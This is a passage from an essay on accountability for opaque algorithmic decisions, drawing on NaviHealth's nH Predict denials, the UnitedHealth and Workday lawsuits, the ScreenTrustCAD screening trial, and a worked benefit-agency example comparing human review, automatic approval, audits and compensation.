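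"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for Marsh's choice. In the earlier illustration, the model was right in 83% of its disagreements with him, which is a reason to follow it, though not one specific to Dale. Marsh's ignorance is also less of an excuse than Herbert's, because Marsh may know that he is ignorant. If he knows that one in five recommended refusals is wrong and still signs all 2,000, he knows that he will wrong about 400 people, even though he can't tell which ones. He can be blamed for taking that risk if he was free to do otherwise.

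### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little freedom to act differently. This protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. They made mistakes, but the automation had put them in a position where mistakes were likely.

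An agency can create a moral crumple zone simply by requiring a signature. If Marsh has forty files to clear and no way to tell good recommendations from bad ones, his signature mostly determines who gets blamed. To find out whether a reviewer has real control, an investigator should ask how much time and information he has and what happens to him when he disagrees with the system.

### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

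In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old who lived alone, went into a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder. NaviHealth's nH Predict program estimated she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Ross and Herman (2023), who investigated the program for the health news site STAT, report that her pain was then at the top of the scale and that she couldn't dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

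The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It then produces a six-page report with an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. But Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay isn't a biological fact. It also depends on whether people have relatives to help them, a home they can get around in, and the money to stay longer. The program may therefore predict quite well when similar patients leave, but not show whether this patient still needs care.

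According to former NaviHealth employees, a case manager collects the medical records, runs the program and either asks for more care or recommends a refusal, and a company doctor makes the final decision. Two days before the refusal in Walter's case, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day figure and asserted that she had recovered too well to qualify. So a qualified person reviewed her case and gave a written reason, but that reason relied on a forecast made from other people's stays.

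After more than a year, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that Walter was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. The insurer, Security Health Plan, declined to discuss her case, citing privacy law.

After the health insurer UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in 2020, departing from the program's estimates became much harder, according to former employees. This can't explain Walter's refusal, which came earlier and from a different insurer, but it shows how an organisation can remove a reviewer's discretion without changing who signs the decision. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that case managers had a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the program's estimates in 2022,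 and within less than 1% in 2023.

The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If the program allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay for a total of 101. One of them might need intravenous antibiotics for 16 days beyond the program's estimate, as happened to a patient whose case a nursing-home association reported to the US Senate. To meet the target, the case manager would then need the other nine to leave a total of 15 days early. She could still ask for the extra 16 days, but at some risk to her job. Amber Lynch, who said that NaviHealth fired her for missing this and other goals, recalled families screaming at her while she explained that she was only the messenger.

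The doctors who made the final decisions may have been a weak safeguard. When staff complained that one doctor kept rejecting their requests for more care, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A NaviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its doctors to read every document.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses the program or any performance goal to refuse care. It says medical directors make these decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that the 1% target is one of several measures and doesn't apply to individual patients. A NaviHealth spokesman says in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* that the predictions "are estimates only". Even if a doctor made every decision, the estimate could have determined most of them.

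### What a court can find out

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Federal law barred several of their claims, but a judge let them argue that the company had broken its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to give the families documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company also had to disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations, and what its internal AI Review Board said about the program. The court denied the families the source code, data and rules because it considered them irrelevant to the contract claims.

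This seems sensible, because the families can show that doctors did not really decide if they know what the staff did with the estimate and what happened to staff who ignored it. They don't need to know how the program calculated anyone's stay. A court may therefore be able to enforce a written commitment that a person will decide, even when the system is opaque.

Litigation is also slow. The order left open whether UnitedHealth used the program to decide coverage. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) postponed the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can cover a class of patients. In August, the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

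The often repeated claim of a "90% error rate" for nH Predict also comes from this lawsuit. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the figure is the alleged share of appealed refusals that were later overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients are said to have appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 refusals may have been wrong much less often, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. When STAT investigated, NaviHealth had published no study of the program's performance that could establish its error rate.

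### When the supplier has to answer

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant is suing the company that made the software instead of the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform without success. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions.

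In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. She dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

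Mobley's remaining claims concern the software's effects on different groups, so he may be able to win without showing why it rejected him. If he wins, suppliers will have a strong reason to test for such effects. But he wouldn't learn from a judgment about group differences whether he should have got any particular job.

### Using the model for something other than refusals

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman looks for ways to benefit from an opaque system while ensuring that people can still explain the final decision. He describes three existing designs, each of which the agency could adapt.

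The first helps doctors to diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It proposes possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor orders the tests and explains her diagnosis using the results, which she knows how to interpret. Similarly, a model could flag that Dale's file lacks a recent assessment of how long she can sit. If Marsh got one and relied on it, nobody would need to know why the model had flagged the gap.

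The model still has some influence over the result, because it helps determine what evidence exists. If it rarely suggests assessments for patients of a certain clinic, their files will be thinner, and no one will be able to tell from Marsh's reasons. Buijsman also assumes that doctors will stay good at choosing tests themselves, but they may lose that skill if they rarely use it.

Another design uses the AI system as an independent second reader. Swedish breast cancer screening normally has two radiologists examine each mammogram. In a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, Karin Dembrower and colleagues had an AI system read the same images from 55,581 women. If any reader flagged an image, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back for further tests. This let the researchers compare different combinations of readers on the same women:

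| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI system alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI system | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI system | 269 |

The AI system and one radiologist found 11 more cancers than two radiologists did, and replacing the second radiologist with the system would halve the number of initial readings by radiologists. The 269 cancers include every one found after any of the three readers flagged an image, so the comparison doesn't count cancers that all three missed.

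The AI system doesn't have to explain a flag, because radiologists then look at the image and further tests provide the grounds for any diagnosis. For women with no flag, a radiologist has also looked at the image and can answer for the result. The agency could have Marsh and the model assess each claim separately and send disagreements to a senior assessor. By an earlier calculation, this could correct most of the model's errors. But senior assessors have no test like a biopsy to show who was right, and they would need time to review 2,300 files. If Marsh and the model agreed to refuse Dale, she would still depend on Marsh having read the file properly.

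The third design comes from a health insurer that John Zerilli and colleagues described in 2019. Its AI system scores each claim, and the insurer automatically pays those with high enough scores. Employees decide the rest without help from AI. They approve many of these claims, and when they reject one, the person who examined it can explain why. The insurer regularly checks a selection of the automatic payments.

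Patients of the American insurer Cigna accuse it of automating denials and have asked a court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members, according to Hoff (2026) in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

### Automatic approval at the benefit agency

Automatic approval would suit the benefit agency best, because claimants mainly need reasons for refusals. In the running example, the model recommends approving 8,000 of 10,000 claims and is wrong about 100 of them. It recommends refusing the other 2,000 and is wrong about 400. Suppose the agency pays the 8,000 automatically and has officials decide the 2,000 themselves, without a recommendation. Suppose also that they are right about 80% of these claims, whether or not the claimant qualifies:

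| | Following the model | Automatic approval, officials decide the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 400 | 80 |
| Wrongly paid | 100 | 420 |
| Total errors | 500 | 500 |

Overall accuracy is 95% either way, but 320 more people get a benefit they are entitled to, and an official can give reasons to everyone who is refused. The agency also pays 320 more people who don't qualify. If officials had enough time to decide 90% of these claims correctly, there would be 40 wrong refusals and 260 wrong payments, so the new arrangement would be more accurate than the model. If the claims are unusually hard and officials get fewer than 80% right, it would be less accurate.

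Buijsman says that approved claims don't need to be contested. That may be true of an insurer that accepts its losses, but a benefit agency might later demand the money back. After Robodebt, nobody should assume that a wrong payment is harmless to the person who receives it. The agency would have to decide in advance not to recover money it paid because of its model's mistake, at least from people who told the truth.

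Officials would also soon realise that they see only claims the model didn't approve, and that most of these fail, so they might start to refuse claims almost automatically. The agency could counter this by adding a random selection of claims the model would have approved, without marking them. This would also show how often the automatic approvals are wrong. The agency must not judge officials by how closely their refusals match the model's, or it will recreate NaviHealth's targets.

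### Records, audits and compensation

Whatever the model's role, someone may have to reconstruct a decision long afterwards. The agency should keep the model's input data, its output and the exact version used. It should also record what Marsh did, including whether he wrote down his own view before he saw the recommendation. An investigator could then rerun Dale's claim and see whether Marsh had made up his mind independently. If the agency rents a language model, its contract has to guarantee access to old versions, because the supplier may have replaced the one that assessed Dale's claim.

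Records don't explain the output, and they help only people who can get them. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients, told Ross and Herman that she often finds the nH Predict report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth, however, says it routinely shares the findings. The families in Minnesota waited more than two years for their court order. Dale would be much better off if the agency sent her the record with the refusal.

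An audit can measure errors that nobody appeals. Suppose an outside body draws 200 of the 2,000 refusals at random, and senior assessors find that 40 were wrong. The error rate among refusals is then about 20%, give or take 5 or 6 percentage points. The sample is much better evidence of the error rate than the outcome of appeals, because the people in it didn't select themselves.

But the audit identifies only 40 of the people the agency wrongly refused. Around 360 others are probably among the 1,800 unchecked files, and the audit doesn't help them unless the agency reopens their claims. The auditor therefore needs the power to demand a response, or at least to publish its findings. An internal body such as UnitedHealth's AI Review Board may improve a system, but the families needed a court order to learn who its members were.

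The law could also make the agency compensate everyone it wrongly refuses, even if no one was careless. Baum and colleagues mention a similar rule that makes a car's registered keeper liable for the damage it causes. Dale wouldn't have to show who was at fault or how the model worked, and the agency would have a financial reason to make fewer mistakes.

The size of that incentive depends on how many mistakes are discovered. If only 40 of the 400 people wrongly refused ever find out, the agency pays a tenth of the compensation it owes, so compensation works better alongside random audits. An agency might also find it cheaper to pay than to improve. And Dale can't get compensation until someone establishes that the refusal was wrong, and she may still need the reasons for that.

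The agency could also decide not to use the model. The judge in the Houston case thought a school district should do this if its algorithm was too secret for due process. Officials would then decide all 10,000 claims. At 80% accuracy they would make 2,000 mistakes instead of 500, though the official who made each decision could explain it. The extra mistakes are hard to justify when automatic approval provides reasons for every refusal without increasing the total number of errors. Giving up the model makes more sense if the agency can't test it properly, or if officials would have no grounds for a refusal apart from the model's output.

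### Justifying the system but not the decision

An organisation can sometimes give good reasons for using a system and still be unable to say why it decided a particular case. An agency, for example, might show that its model makes fewer mistakes than officials do, that the mistakes don't fall mainly on one group, and that people can appeal. According to Buijsman, defenders of opaque systems hold a view of procedural justice on which this would be enough, because each decision is justified as long as the agency applied the procedure consistently.

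Sometimes a justification of the system is all that anyone needs. People whose claims the agency approves have little reason to ask why, unless it might later demand the money back. If a screening programme calls a woman back, her further tests will give her reasons. If self-driving cars were clearly safer than human drivers, insisting on reasons would lead to more deaths. Baum and colleagues accept that such cars might be permissible, even though a person couldn't take over quickly enough to be responsible for what happened in an emergency.

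A procedure that is right 95% of the time isn't enough to justify refusing someone a benefit that the law guarantees her if she meets its conditions. The statute that covers Dale entitles her to the benefit if she can't work for a full day. An American judge took a similar view of nursing-home care in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), ruling that patients had a right to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy and that the government couldn't allow refusals based on unauthorised blanket rules. NaviHealth says that its doctors assess patients individually, but Toby Edelman, a lawyer who has represented Medicare patients for decades, told Ross and Herman that performance goals tied to an algorithm are incompatible with individual assessment.

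The accuracy figure can therefore justify the agency's decision to buy the model, but not Marsh's decision to refuse Dale's claim. With automatic approval, the letter to Dale could name the medical finding Marsh relied on and explain why he gave less weight to the specialist's report. The letter would need to mention the model only to explain that an official decided the claim because the model had not approved it.
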